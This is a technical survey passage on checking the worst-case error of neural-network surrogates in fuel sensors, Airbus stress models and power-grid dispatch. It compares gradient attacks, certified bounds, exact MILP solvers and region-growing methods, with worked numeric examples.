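Two industrial studies ran attacks, bounds and an exact solver on the same networks at the same 1,000 recorded operating points, so we can see how far each method was from the true worst case. Wong and colleagues, at Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University, tested the fuel-injection sensor in 2020. Ducoffe and colleagues tested stress surrogates at Airbus in 2024. The Airbus networks were research prototypes that the company was already improving on, so their failure rates apply only to those prototypes.

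### Five error figures for one fuel sensor

Wong and colleagues trained the 32-neuron network on 20,000 examples and kept 1,000 others for testing. The perturbation box covered the observed noise of 1% and 0.1% in the two sensors. They then calculated the mean relative error over the test set in five ways.

| Measure | Treatment of each test example | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | unaltered readings | 6.61% |
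| Random noise | average over 1,000 random draws from the box | 8.76% |
| PGD | ten gradient steps | 43.88% |
| MILP | exact worst case in the box | 45.63% |
| Dual bound | guaranteed upper limit on the error | 50.09% |

Random noise added about 2 points to the clean error, while the worst noise of the same size added 39. The flight-arrival network showed the same contrast. The random-noise figure is an average over the draws, so it reflects typical operation, not the worst case. An engineer who saw only the 8.76% figure could reasonably conclude that sensor noise hardly matters.

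The gap of 1.75 points between PGD and MILP is error that the attack failed to find. On average, PGD reached 96% of the exact worst-case error. Wong and colleagues could measure this shortfall only because the network was small enough for MILP to compute the worst case exactly.

The remaining 4.46 points, between MILP and the dual bound, are slack in the bound, which no noise within the box can cause. The bound comes from Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). Their method uses the dual of the linear relaxation, a companion problem in which every admissible solution gives a valid limit on the output. The program can therefore calculate a solution from a formula instead of optimising. In the usual version, both lines that enclose an unstable neuron have the slope u / (u − l), which is 0.75 for the two-neuron network.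 The resulting limits on y are 0.475 and 1.75, while the true range is 0.6 to 1.7.

PGD and the dual bound would still have placed the mean worst-case error between 43.88% and 50.09% if the fuel network had been too large for MILP. That range would be precise enough for many engineering decisions.

### Why small fuel quantities do worst

The exact worst-case error averaged 125% in the lowest fifth of the range, mainly because dividing by a small recorded quantity inflates the percentage. The absolute error is roughly 0.12 to 0.15 of full scale in every fifth, so the worst noise moves the estimate by about the same amount whatever the recorded quantity.

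The smallest quantities also contribute the most to the overall figure of 45.63%. If the test examples were spread evenly over the five bands, which roughly fits the published averages, the lowest band would account for more than half of it. A manufacturer who cares mostly about large injections would learn little from this figure.

### Training on the guaranteed limits

Ordinary training reduces the squared error (f(x) − t)², where t is the recorded quantity. Wong and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the largest squared error anywhere in the box B. The dual method supplies a number J(c) such that

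c · f(z) ≤ J(c) for every z in B.

Setting c = 1 gives an upper limit on the output, U = J(1). Setting c = −1 gives −f(z) ≤ J(−1), so L = −J(−1) is a lower limit. The squared error is a parabola with its lowest point at t, so over the interval from L to U it is largest at one of the two ends. Therefore

max (f(z) − t)² over all z in B ≤ max( (L − t)², (U − t)² ).

The right-hand side is the robust squared error. Suppose the recorded value t at the small network's operating point is 1.0. The ordinary squared error is (1.1 − 1.0)² = 0.01. With the dual limits of 0.475 and 1.75, the robust squared error is 0.563, the larger of (0.475 − 1.0)² ≈ 0.276 and (1.75 − 1.0)² ≈ 0.563. The exact worst case is (1.7 − 1.0)² = 0.49. Backpropagation can pass through the formulas for L and U as well as the network, so training adjusts the weights to move whichever limit is further from t closer to it.

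Wong and colleagues also trained a network on randomly perturbed readings, as a simpler alternative. The table also includes a variant called targeted training, which applies the robust error only to large quantities.

| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD | MILP | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
| With random noise | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
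| Robust | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Targeted | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

Robust training cut the exact worst-case error from 45.63% to 16.51%, but it raised the clean error from 6.61% to 10.78%. The network therefore makes most of the remaining worst-case error even without noise, and the worst noise adds only 5.7 percentage points. Under random noise, the standard network is still more accurate, with an error of 8.76% against 10.89% for the robust network, so robust training is useful only if someone needs to limit the error under the worst noise.

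Training with random noise lowered the worst case by about 10 points and barely reduced clean accuracy. The worst case was still twice the robust network's.

The dual bound was also much tighter after robust training. Its gap to the exact value was 0.33 points, compared with 4.46 for the standard network. The loss penalises slack in the bound as well as real sensitivity, so training favours weights that make the bound tight. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in image classifiers. Bounds of this kind were very loose on normally trained networks and close to exact on networks trained using those bounds. A loose bound on an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence that the network itself is highly sensitive.

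### Protecting only the large quantities

Accuracy usually matters more for large injections than for small ones, so Wong and colleagues tried to buy robustness only there. They minimised

0.8 × (ordinary squared error over all examples) + 0.2 × (robust squared error over examples with t between 0.6 and 1.0).

The ordinary term keeps the small quantities in training, because the network needs the full range of data to generalise well. In the range from 0.6 to 1.0, the targeted network's clean error was 3%, against 2.7% for the standard network, and the worst-case error fell from 17.78% to 10.69%. Full robust training reduced the worst-case error there slightly more, to about 10%, but its clean error was about 7%. Targeting this range sacrificed protection elsewhere, and the network's exact worst-case error in the lowest fifth was still 107%.

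Wong and colleagues describe the 10.69% as a guarantee of "at most" that much relative error in the upper range. But it is an average of worst cases, so the error on a single reading can exceed it. For quantities between 0.6 and 0.8, the exact worst cases average 11.97%, so some must be above 10.69%. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) warns that a small average error does not imply a small worst-case error. Averaging the worst cases creates the same problem. A specification for individual readings would have to state the largest worst-case error, and even that would cover only the boxes around the 1,000 test examples.

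There seems to be no direct follow-up to the fuel study. Later work on virtual sensors has looked at cruder faults than one per cent noise. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests six kinds of model against failures such as drift, occlusion and calibration error. It found widespread fragility, but gradient-boosted trees, which are not neural networks, held up well enough to serve as a strong baseline.

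### The Airbus sequence of attack, bounds and solver

Airlines often schedule structural maintenance as if every aircraft in a fleet had seen the same hard service. Predicting the stresses on each aircraft from its own flight history could avoid unnecessary work, but the full simulations are too slow for that much data. The Airbus surrogates predict 81 stresses from 216 loads, using two hidden layers of 165 ReLU neurons each. Ducoffe and colleagues trained five of them, for between 2 and 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and checked each test point against the bow tie rule on drift. A surrogate that breaks this rule is not necessarily wrong, as the example of opposing loads showed. In the paper's first version, Ducoffe and colleagues call the requirement "by no means finalised".

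Airbus had previously checked stability by sampling random inputs around each point, which was slow with 216 loads and still left some inputs unchecked. The new procedure has three stages, and only the points left unresolved by one stage go on to the next.

1. PGD attacks each stress in both directions, with 20 steps per attack. One broken limit is enough to classify the point as unstable.
2. CROWN computes bounds on all 81 stresses for the remaining points. If every bound stays within the bow tie, the point is stable.
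3. A MILP solver decides the rest, with a limit of 300 seconds per point.

For the network trained for 2 epochs, PGD found counterexamples at 442 of the 1,000 points. CROWN proved 554 of the other 558 stable, and MILP proved the last 4. For the 500-epoch network, PGD found counterexamples at 448 points, CROWN proved 529 stable, and MILP proved the remaining 23. No point reached the time limit for either network.

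Ducoffe and colleagues also timed the solver alone and with only one of the other stages, on a computer with an Apple M2 Pro processor.

| Stages | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| MILP | 267 s | 1,091 s |
| CROWN, then MILP | 267 s | 827 s |
| PGD, then MILP | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| PGD, CROWN, then MILP | 16.6 s | 320 s |

The full sequence was 16 times as fast as MILP alone for the 2-epoch network and about 3 times as fast for the 500-epoch one. The differences between the run times show roughly how long the solver needed for each kind of point.

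| Kind of point | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 442 points, 260 s | 448 points, 517 s |
| Stable, and CROWN can prove it | 554 points, 5 s | 529 points, 261 s |
| Stable, but CROWN cannot prove it | 4 points, 4 s | 23 points, 307 s |

The unstable points took up most of the solver's time on the 2-epoch network, and PGD dealt with them in under 11 seconds. CROWN saved almost no time there because the MILP program starts with its own bound calculation, which settled all but four of the stable points. On the 500-epoch network, however, CROWN took 1.9 seconds and saved about 260 seconds.

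The last 23 points then took 307 of the 320 seconds, or about 13 seconds each. More training had loosened the bounds without making the network more stable, since 44.8% of points failed after 500 epochs and 44.2% after 2. In the first version of the paper, Ducoffe and colleagues suspected that overfitting contributed to the instability. They also expect run times to rise as they make the models more stable, because the attack will settle fewer points and leave more for the formal methods. The 16-fold gain is therefore probably a poor guide to how the sequence would perform on a finished product.

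Running CROWN before PGD might save a little more time. CROWN took 3.3 seconds for all 1,000 points of the 2-epoch network and would have left 446 points for PGD to attack. If PGD's run time is proportional to the number of points, the total would drop from 16.6 to about 12 seconds. Ducoffe and colleagues mention this order but give no timing for it.

### What Airbus did next

Airbus released the procedure as open-source software, Airobas. In a talk that November, *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe (2024) reported that most of the 81 outputs were naturally robust and about 40% were problematic. Her team had begun to train on guaranteed bounds, much as Wong and colleagues had, penalizing bounds that left the permitted range. When they trained separate networks this way for five of the problematic outputs, the share of points that attacks could break fell by 5–10%. By the following spring,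 Ducoffe was teaching the bounding software with an exercise on sensor noise in regression (*Introducing DECOMON*, 2025).

*Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, 2025) later used the same surrogates to test a method for finding which loads are responsible for instability. The method looks for a small set of loads that guarantees stability when held at their recorded values, however much the other loads vary within the box. For the two-neuron network and the requirement y ≥ 0.65, x2 alone is such a set, because y never falls below 1.0 when x2 is fixed at 0.5. Fixing x1 at 0.5 is not enough, because y drops to 0.6 when x2 falls to 0.4.

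With the exact solver alone, the search took almost 19 minutes per explanation and left an average of 107 loads in the set. Adding attacks and bounds, and testing many loads at once, reduced the time to 2.14 seconds and the average set to 36 loads. The results were preliminary, but a structural engineer can examine 36 loads much more easily than 107.

Testing loads in groups requires care, because two loads can each be harmless alone and break the limit together. Linear bounds solve this by showing separately how far each input can lower the bound. One of the bounds for the two-neuron network was y ≥ 3 x2 − 0.65, which equals 0.85 at the operating point, 0.20 above the requirement. Letting x1 vary doesn't lower this bound, while letting x2 vary lowers it by up to 0.30. The program can therefore let any group of inputs vary together if their maximum reductions add up to no more than 0.20.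 Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, developed the idea into a general method and tested it on image classifiers.

### How far to trust a failed attack

PGD found a counterexample at every point that MILP showed to be unstable, for both networks in the published comparison. This is weaker evidence that PGD can find violations in individual stresses, because each point had 162 limits and breaking any one was enough. PGD could miss a violation in one stress and still classify the point correctly by finding one in another. It could not do this with a surrogate that has a single output.

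Many of the Airbus points may also have been easy to attack, with violations well inside the box. Ducoffe and colleagues accept that more stable models might need stronger attacks. A network that is more stable but still has violations leaves an attack only a small region to find. Reducing the input range of the two-neuron network has a similar effect. When inputs can move by 0.1, those that break the requirement y ≥ 0.65 fill 1.2% of the original square. When they can move by only 0.09, a violation still exists, but the share drops to 0.06%.

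Tjeng and colleagues observed this in digit classifiers, where PGD was far more likely to miss a counterexample if the smallest perturbation that caused an error was nearly as large as the box allowed. They also trained four versions of one network design, each for robustness to a different perturbation size, and tested each at that size. Among images that the network classified correctly when unaltered but that had a counterexample in their box, PGD failed to find one for 11% at the smallest size and 43% at the largest.

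PGD can miss the worst case partly because of how it moves. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a robustly trained network that still correctly classified PGD's worst image as an eight. An exact solver found another image in the same box that the network classified as a two. Unless its steps become small enough, PGD can bounce between the edges of the box and never reach the worst-case corner. The gradient may also point away from the true worst case.

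In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) produced such failures on purpose. They trained 26 classifiers to be wrong at chosen inputs but resist attacks everywhere else, which yielded 206 counterexamples that strong attacks did not find. The training to resist attacks was ordinary adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a network and train it on the results. A developer who hardens a surrogate against PGD and then tests it with PGD could therefore get a clean result even though counterexamples remain.

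Hardening does not always have this effect. On the robustly trained fuel sensor, PGD came within 0.11 points of the exact worst-case error, closer than it did on the standard one. However, that network has only 32 neurons, which may have made counterexamples easier to find.

On the 500-epoch Airbus network, the two formal stages took 309 of the 320 seconds and found no new violations. They did prove that the 552 points where the attack had failed were stable.

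## Comparing the network with the true system during the search

The Airbus search measured drift, and the fuel-sensor search measured error against a fixed recorded quantity, so neither needed a new correct answer when the inputs changed. A search for true error needs one at every input it tries, including inputs that appear in no dataset.

Suppose the two-neuron network is a surrogate for a system that follows the law

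g(x) = 4 x2² + 0.1.

The network and the law both give 1.1 at the operating point, so a test there finds no error, but they differ elsewhere in the square.

| Input | Network, y | Law, g | Drift | y − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1.7 | 1.54 | +0.6 | +0.16 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.74 | −0.5 | −0.14 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 1.3 | 1.54 | +0.2 | −0.24 |

The largest true error in the square is 0.24, at (0.4, 0.6), where the output has drifted by only 0.2. A search for the largest drift ends at (0.6, 0.6). An engineer who checked only that input against the law would find an error of 0.16 and could wrongly conclude that the network meets a tolerance of 0.2.

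### Optimality conditions inside the solver

Optimal power flow is the calculation of the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading the grid. Operators solve it for many demand patterns, and a trained network can return settings much faster than an optimiser. The correct settings are the result of an optimisation, so there is no simple formula to compare with the network. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) instead used the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that only the cheapest settings satisfy.

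A grid with two generators shows the idea. One produces up to 60 MW at a cost of 10 per MWh, and the other has no limit but costs 30. Settings p1 and p2 are the cheapest for a demand d exactly when

p1 + p2 = d, 0 ≤ p1 ≤ 60, p2 ≥ 0 and p2 (60 − p1) = 0.

The last condition means that the expensive generator runs only if the cheap one is at full output. It multiplies two unknowns, which a MILP does not allow, but a big-M encoding with a binary variable r can replace the product:

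60 − p1 ≤ M r

p2 ≤ M (1 − r)

The cheap generator must be at its limit when r = 0, and the expensive one must be off when r = 1. For a demand of 80 MW, the only solution is 60 MW from the cheap generator and 20 MW from the expensive one.

In a full grid, every limit on a line or generator has a condition of this kind. Either the grid is at the limit, or relaxing the limit slightly would save no money. Venzke and colleagues put these conditions into the same MILP as the network's ReLU constraints, with the demands as shared inputs. The solver then searched for the largest gap between a generator's predicted and optimal settings, as a percentage of that generator's range. They used the DC version of the problem, a linear approximation for which the conditions are exact.

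Their networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, so the results cover a whole operating range. The table compares the MILP's answer with the network's performance on 100,000 random demand patterns, 80% of which were training data. Each figure is an average over five networks. A bus is a point where lines, loads or generators connect.

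| Grid | Average gap, test set | Largest gap, all samples | Worst case, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 0.06% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 30 buses | 0.03% | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| 39 buses | 0.30% | 6.2% | 64.4% |
| 57 buses | 0.03% | 0.5% | 18.6% |
| 118 buses | 3.35% | 35.0% | 265.7% |

On the 57-bus grid, the worst case was almost 38 times the largest gap in the samples. The largest gap in the test set alone could not have been larger than that sample maximum, since the samples include the test set.

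An optimal setting always lies within the generator's range, so a gap above 100% means the prediction is physically impossible. In 12 of the 25 networks, the worst gap was at the slack generator, which makes up any difference between demand and the output of the other generators. The network does not set this generator directly, so errors in the other settings can add up there. The worst extra cost was at most 3.8% of the cost at full load, but this is weak evidence that the predictions are safe to use, because settings that break the grid's limits can be cheap.

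The worst-case demands lay at the edges of the load range. When Venzke and colleagues cut 8 percentage points from each end, every worst-case figure on three of the grids fell below 20% of its original value. They therefore suggest training a network on a wider range than it will operate in.

Including the correct answer, through the KKT conditions, made the search much harder. Without these conditions, searching for predictions that break the grid's limits took 1.4 minutes on average across seven grids of up to 300 buses. The solver found generator violations of up to 998 MW on the 118-bus grid, where the samples had shown 149 MW, and proved that no allowed demand would overload a line on the 57-bus grid. With the conditions, the 118-bus grid took 25.6 minutes, and the grids with 162 and 300 buses were still unsolved after three hours.

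Venzke and colleagues weakened these guarantees by fixing the state of every neuron that was always on or always off in the samples, which was more than half of the neurons. If such a neuron switches at some demand outside the samples, the MILP leaves that demand out of the search, and the real worst case could be higher than the one it finds. Fixing only neurons whose proven bounds rule out switching would avoid this.

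*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KKT conditions are unnecessary for measuring only how much money the predictions waste. The reference settings then need only be feasible, because the solver maximises the network's cost minus the reference cost and so makes the reference as cheap as possible. On a 300-bus grid whose total demand could vary by 2%, this shortcut cut the solution time from 1,303 to 421 seconds. It would fail for measuring the gap between the predicted and reference settings, because the solver would choose whichever feasible settings lay furthest from the prediction, even if they were not the cheapest.

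The conditions can also help in training. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) added violations of them to the training loss, which reduced the worst-case gap in all three cases tested.

### Enclosing a nonlinear system

Straight lines can enclose the curve 4 x2² + 0.1, just as they enclose tanh in Marabou. For x2 between 0.4 and 0.6, the tangent at 0.5 lies below the curve and the line joining its ends lies above it:

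4 x2 − 0.9 ≤ g ≤ 4 x2 − 0.86.

The solver treats the correct answer as an unknown that can take any value between the lines. It finds that the network can be at most 0.24 too low and at most 0.20 too high. The 0.24 bound is exact because the upper line meets the curve at x2 = 0.6. The 0.20 bound is loose because it comes from the input (0.6, 0.6), where the error according to the law is only 0.16. More line segments would tighten it.

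Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) applied this to networks that infer a system's state from sensor readings in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*. Often no formula gives the state from the readings, but a forward model predicts the readings from the state. They therefore searched over states, so the correct answer was known from the start.

1. Give each state variable and each sensor's noise an interval.
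2. Enclose every nonlinear function in the forward model between piecewise-linear limits.
3. Put the enclosed forward model and the network into one MILP, with the readings as the output of one and the input of the other.
4. Maximise the gap between the true state and the network's estimate.
5. Run the worst case through the original forward model and the network to see how much of the gap is real.

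Because state and noise are separate unknowns, the search also covers the awkward case in which two different states produce the same reading.

The case study was an aircraft fuel gauge. Its network estimates the mass of fuel in a tank from nine pressure readings and three acceleration readings. The true state consists of the fuel mass, roll, pitch and outside air pressure. No formula was available for the height of the fuel at each sensor, so Sidrane and colleagues took the heights from a computer model of the tank, stored as a table of 7,488 cells. They solved one MILP per cell, which took an hour and a half on 148 processor cores.

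The certified worst-case error was about 15%, and most cells had a limit between 5% and 10%. Random sampling, with 63,000 samples for each band of fuel mass, found much smaller errors. Replaying the solver's worst cases through the original model gave errors close to the certified limits, so the gap between the sampled and certified errors arose mostly because sampling missed the worst cases, not because the enclosure was loose.

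The guarantee applies only when all 12 noise values stay within three standard deviations. For independent Gaussian noise, the probability of this is 0.9973^12, or 96.81%. About one set of readings in 31 would fall outside the guarantee, which is a lot for an aircraft instrument. Wider noise intervals would cover more readings, but the certified error would stay the same or rise.

Enclosure is also an option for the AC equations of real power grids, which Giraud and colleagues note are often intractable to encode exactly. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) uses a convex relaxation of both the equations and the network.

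### Running a simulator during an attack

Sun runs the original simulator at every step of a gradient attack. For a single output, the gradient of the squared true error is

∇ ½(f − g)² = (f − g)(∇f − ∇g),

so the attack uses the simulator's slopes as well as its answer.

The two-neuron network shows why the attack needs the law's slopes. At (0.425, 0.575), the network's output is 0.12 too low. The network's gradient is (3, 3) and the law's is (0, 4.6), so the error's gradient is (3, −1.6). To increase the shortfall, the attack lowers x1 and raises x2, and one step of 0.025 in each takes it to the true worst case at (0.4, 0.6). If the attack recomputes the correct answer but uses only the network's gradient, it lowers both inputs. The largest error it then finds is 0.16, at (0.4, 0.55), and after that it moves further from the worst case.

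Sun found the same pattern in a surrogate for Burgers' equation, a simple model of a moving fluid. The table gives the mean squared true error on 50 inputs after 100 steps of each attack, with the same perturbation limit.

| What the attack maximises | True error, in millionths |
|---|---|
| (no attack) | 102 |
| Drift | 96 |
| Error against the nominal truth | 94 |
| Error against the nearest of 20,000 stored solutions | 124 |
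| True error, ignoring the simulator's slopes | 92 |
| True error, using the simulator's slopes | 273 |

Three of the attacks produced inputs where the surrogate was slightly more accurate than before the attack. They changed its output, but the correct output changed too. A team relying on any of the three could have concluded that the surrogate was robust.

The full attack also did best on Darcy flow, which describes steady flow through a porous material, and on the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations. For the largest perturbations of the Darcy surrogate, it produced 2.5 times the error of the next best attack. For the largest Navier–Stokes perturbations, however, a variant that ignored some of the simulator's slopes found a slightly higher average error, so the full attack had not found the worst case there.

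Chen and colleagues measured how much such an attack can miss. Their attack replaced the optimiser with a quick lower bound on the optimal cost, built from 50,000 solved examples. On the 300-bus grid with a 1% variation in total demand, it found an excess cost of $562,348 in 7 seconds, while the exact solver took 166 seconds to prove a maximum of $564,263. With a 5% variation, the attack found $572,166 in 49 seconds, 12% below the exact maximum of $651,164, which took the solver almost three hours to find.

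### Training on the inputs found

Sun retrained the Burgers surrogate on the inputs that the full attack found, using the simulator's outputs as targets. A simpler alternative retrained it on randomly perturbed inputs, also with newly simulated outputs. The table gives the error in millionths, before any attack and after the most damaging of seven attacks.

| Training | Usual inputs, clean | Usual inputs, attacked | Shifted inputs, clean | Shifted inputs, attacked |
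|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 102 | 273 | 894 | 1,458 |
| Random perturbations | 0.6 | 6.8 | 398 | 770 |
| Full attack | 6.5 | 13.8 | 138 | 272 |

Training on the attack's inputs worked best for inputs unlike the original data. For familiar inputs, random perturbations worked better even under attack, so a surrogate that stays near known operating points may not need the more resource-intensive method. The new answers were essential. When Sun trained on random perturbations but kept the old answers as targets, error under attack increased nearly five times as much as it did for the original surrogate.

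The computation is slow. For a batch of 50 Burgers inputs, one step of the full attack took 0.63 seconds, about 76 times as long as a step of the drift attack. For Navier–Stokes, Sun estimated that one pass through 1,150 training examples would take 21 hours on one graphics processor, and stopped after six rounds of training.

Many commercial simulators do not provide gradients. Estimating them by changing one input value at a time would take 131,072 simulations per step for a 256 × 256 grid. Running the simulator on the inputs chosen by the attack is still worthwhile, because its outputs are correct training targets even when the attack was weak.

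### Choosing between the methods

| Treatment of the correct answer | Result | Main cost | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact encoding | exact worst-case error, if the solver finishes | many extra binary variables | linear or piecewise-linear equations, or a linear optimisation problem |
| Enclosure | upper limit on the error, plus a lower limit from replay | extra variables for every nonlinear function | a formula or table for every part of the system |
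| Simulation during an attack | lower limit on the worst-case error | a simulation at every step | a working simulator, preferably with slopes |

An attack can also give an exact solver a better starting point, but this is not enough when the problem is too large. On a 1,354-bus grid where each load could vary by 5%, Chen and colleagues' attack found an excess cost of about $381,000 in 67 seconds. The solver hardly improved on that in six hours, and the best upper limit was $26 million, which left a range far too wide for a safety decision.

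In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) argue that such advance searches take a lot of computation and are too pessimistic, because a few bad inputs can rule out a network that is nearly always accurate. They instead check each prediction when it is made. A second network predicts prices, and a short calculation uses these to give a guaranteed lower limit on the optimal cost.

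In the two-generator grid, suppose the demand is 80 MW for one hour and the first network predicts settings of 50 and 30, which cost 1,400. If the second network predicts a price of 25, then every allowed pair of settings satisfies

10 p1 + 30 p2 = 25 (p1 + p2) − 15 p1 + 5 p2 ≥ 25 × 80 − 15 × 60 = 1,100.

The prediction is therefore at most 300 above the optimum. The real excess is 200, since the optimum is 1,200. If this limit exceeds the tolerance, the program discards the prediction and calls a conventional optimiser. On a grid with 9,241 buses, the combination was more than 1,000 times as fast as the optimiser alone while guaranteeing an excess of at most 2%. The combination suits planning studies with many thousands of cases. It is less suitable where a slow answer is dangerous, because difficult cases still need the optimiser.

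### When there are only noisy measurements

If a virtual sensor has only recorded data behind it, true error at an unrecorded input is impossible to calculate, but an assumption about how fast the correct answer can change still limits it. If a measurement t at input xᵢ is accurate to within η, and the correct answer changes by at most K per unit of distance, then

|g(x) − t| ≤ η + K |x − xᵢ|.

Suppose an engineer knows only that the system modeled by the two-neuron network depends on x2 alone and that its output changes by at most 5 per unit of x2. If the output measured at the operating point is 1.1, accurate to within 0.05, the correct output at (0.4, 0.6) is between 0.55 and 1.65. The network returns 1.3 there, so its error could be anywhere from zero to 0.75. Measuring 1.54 at (0.4, 0.6) with the same accuracy would narrow the error to between 0.19 and 0.29. New measurements at the inputs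 an attack finds can therefore be more useful than a larger random sample.

The resulting guarantee holds only if K and η are large enough. Data can show that either value is too small but cannot confirm that it is large enough.

### Errors in the reference

Even a detailed model differs from the real system. If the reference model is wrong by at most δ anywhere in the box, the network's error relative to the real system is at most its certified error plus δ. With δ = 0.05, the limit for the two-neuron network rises from 0.24 to 0.29. A counterexample proves a real violation only if the network's error relative to the reference model exceeds the tolerance by more than δ.

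The difficulty is justifying a value for δ. Venzke and colleagues measure error against the DC solution, so even a network with zero measured error could choose unsuitable settings for the real AC grid. Sidrane and colleagues' fuel model fixes the total acceleration at 10 m/s², close to ordinary gravity, so its guarantee does not cover a steep turn or strong turbulence, when the same fuel presses harder on the sensors.

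A search for the largest disagreement may also lead toward inputs where the reference simulator is wrong. On Burgers and Navier–Stokes, Sun's full attack produced perturbations with finer ripples than the other attacks did, and numerical simulators are often least accurate for fine detail. Rerunning the simulator on the worst inputs with a finer grid would show whether the error comes from the surrogate or the simulator.

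## From single operating points to the whole operating range

The Airbus and fuel-sensor studies each checked boxes surrounding 1,000 recorded operating points. A proof for those boxes does not cover inputs outside them, and a network in service constantly receives new combinations of inputs.

### How little the boxes cover

The smallest power grid that Giraud and colleagues study has 42 loads, each of which can vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. Suppose an engineer draws a box around a recorded demand pattern and lets each load move by 5 percentage points either way. The box spans a quarter of each load's range, so its share of the whole range is

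(1/4)^42 ≈ 5 × 10^−26.

A thousand such boxes cover at most 5 × 10^−23 of the operating range's volume. Even a box that spans 90% of every load's range covers only 1.2% of that volume, or about 10^−23 for the largest grid in the study, which has 503 loads.

Measuring the boxes by volume exaggerates the problem, because real loads tend to rise and fall together. Giraud and colleagues draw their demand patterns with a correlation of 0.75 between loads. Even so, by a rough calculation, a new pattern from that distribution has only about a 1% chance of landing in at least one of the 1,000 boxes. Almost all of that chance comes from patterns in which nearly every load is close to 60%.

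Covering the whole range with a grid of boxes becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of n inputs produces 2^n cells, as *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) points out, so partitioning suits problems where only a few inputs vary. This gives 4.4 trillion cells for 42 loads and 6 × 10^29 for 99. At a millisecond per cell, a verifier would need 139 years for the 42-load case.

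### Growing a region without violations

Instead of fixing the size of the box, an engineer can ask how large it can get. Chehade, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LEVIS*, start from the smallest-perturbation query. With the requirement written so that f(x) > 0 means safe, the solver finds

min ‖x − c‖ over all x with f(x) ≤ 0,

where c is the chosen centre. Everything closer to c than this minimum is safe. For the two-neuron network and the requirement y ≥ 0.65, the answer at (0.5, 0.5) was 0.0875. If the network's operating range runs from 0 to 1 for both inputs, that box covers 3% of it.

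The centre may simply be close to one edge of a much larger safe region. A procedure called LEVIS-α therefore moves it:

1. Find the nearest violation, b.
2. Search from c in the direction directly away from b for the first violation on the other side.
3. Search for similar pairs of violations along perpendicular directions.
4. Move c to the average of all the points found, and repeat until the size of the box settles.

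The searches along a direction use the same optimisation problem with one more constraint,

x = c + k (d cos θ + q sin θ), k > 0,

where d points from b towards c, q is perpendicular to d, and θ sets the angle. An angle of 0° gives the opposite side and 90° a perpendicular direction.

In the two-neuron network, b is (0.4875, 0.4125). The line from b through the centre meets no further violation and leaves the operating range at (0.571, 1). Taking that exit point as the other boundary gives a midpoint of (0.529, 0.706). The box around this new centre has a half-width of 0.294 and covers 35% of the range, so moving the centre once made the proved area 11 times larger.

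LEVIS-β collects many regions. After finding each one, it searches in a chosen direction for the first violation. It then picks a new centre outside the regions already found but before that violation, so the new centre must be safe.

Chehade and colleagues tested both procedures on a network for a 9-bus grid that predicts three generator settings from three demands. The settings had to stay within the generators' limits. Around the nominal demands of 125, 90 and 100 MW, the exact query gave a box with a half-width of 16.24, compared with 4.52 from a simpler bound on how fast the output can change. The data had been generated by adding 10% noise to the nominal demands. If no demand moved by more than 10%, the largest change was 12.5 MW, so the exact query's box covered the whole dataset.

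Chehade and colleagues also tried a sphere, with a radius of 28.12, and an octahedron, which limits the sum of the changes, with a radius of 47.28. The published radii imply volumes of about 34,000 for the box, 93,000 for the sphere and 141,000 for the octahedron, so the box has the smallest volume, although they chose it partly for having the largest. Their other reason, that boxes fit together with fewer gaps, is correct.

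LEVIS-β found 52 regions with half-widths from 0.10 to 23.58 and a median of 0.42. The largest has about 177,000 times the volume of a region of median half-width, so the number of regions is a poor guide to coverage. The small regions clustered near the edge of the safe region. This may be because boxes can follow a sloping edge only by getting smaller and smaller, as with the wedge of violations in the two-neuron network.

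That wedge also makes the safe region non-convex, so a straight line between two safe inputs can pass through a violation. The proof that LEVIS-α settles on a final box holds only for convex regions. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge that in a non-convex region the centre could jump back and forth between two areas joined by a narrow neck, though they expect this to be rare. Such a failure would waste time but would not make any box unsafe.

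Their faster solver, which they used for image classifiers, first solves an approximate problem without integer variables, then adds those variables only for the neurons left undecided. It finds the nearest violation only under certain conditions. Otherwise, the nearest violation is closer than the one it returns, so the reported region is too large and contains a violation.

Joining regions works well for a fixed limit, such as a generator's capacity. A drift tolerance is harder to extend, because each region's proof bounds the output's change from its value at that region's centre. Two neighbouring inputs in different regions can both pass while their outputs differ by more than the tolerance.

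### Splitting the range into cells

If few inputs vary, a verifier can cover the entire operating range with cells and check each one. The table shows how much of the two-neuron network's range an exact solver can prove safe when the cells are squares of equal size.

| Cells | Cells proved | Share of the range proved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 16 | 9 | 56% |
| 64 | 40 | 63% |
| 256 | 177 | 69% |

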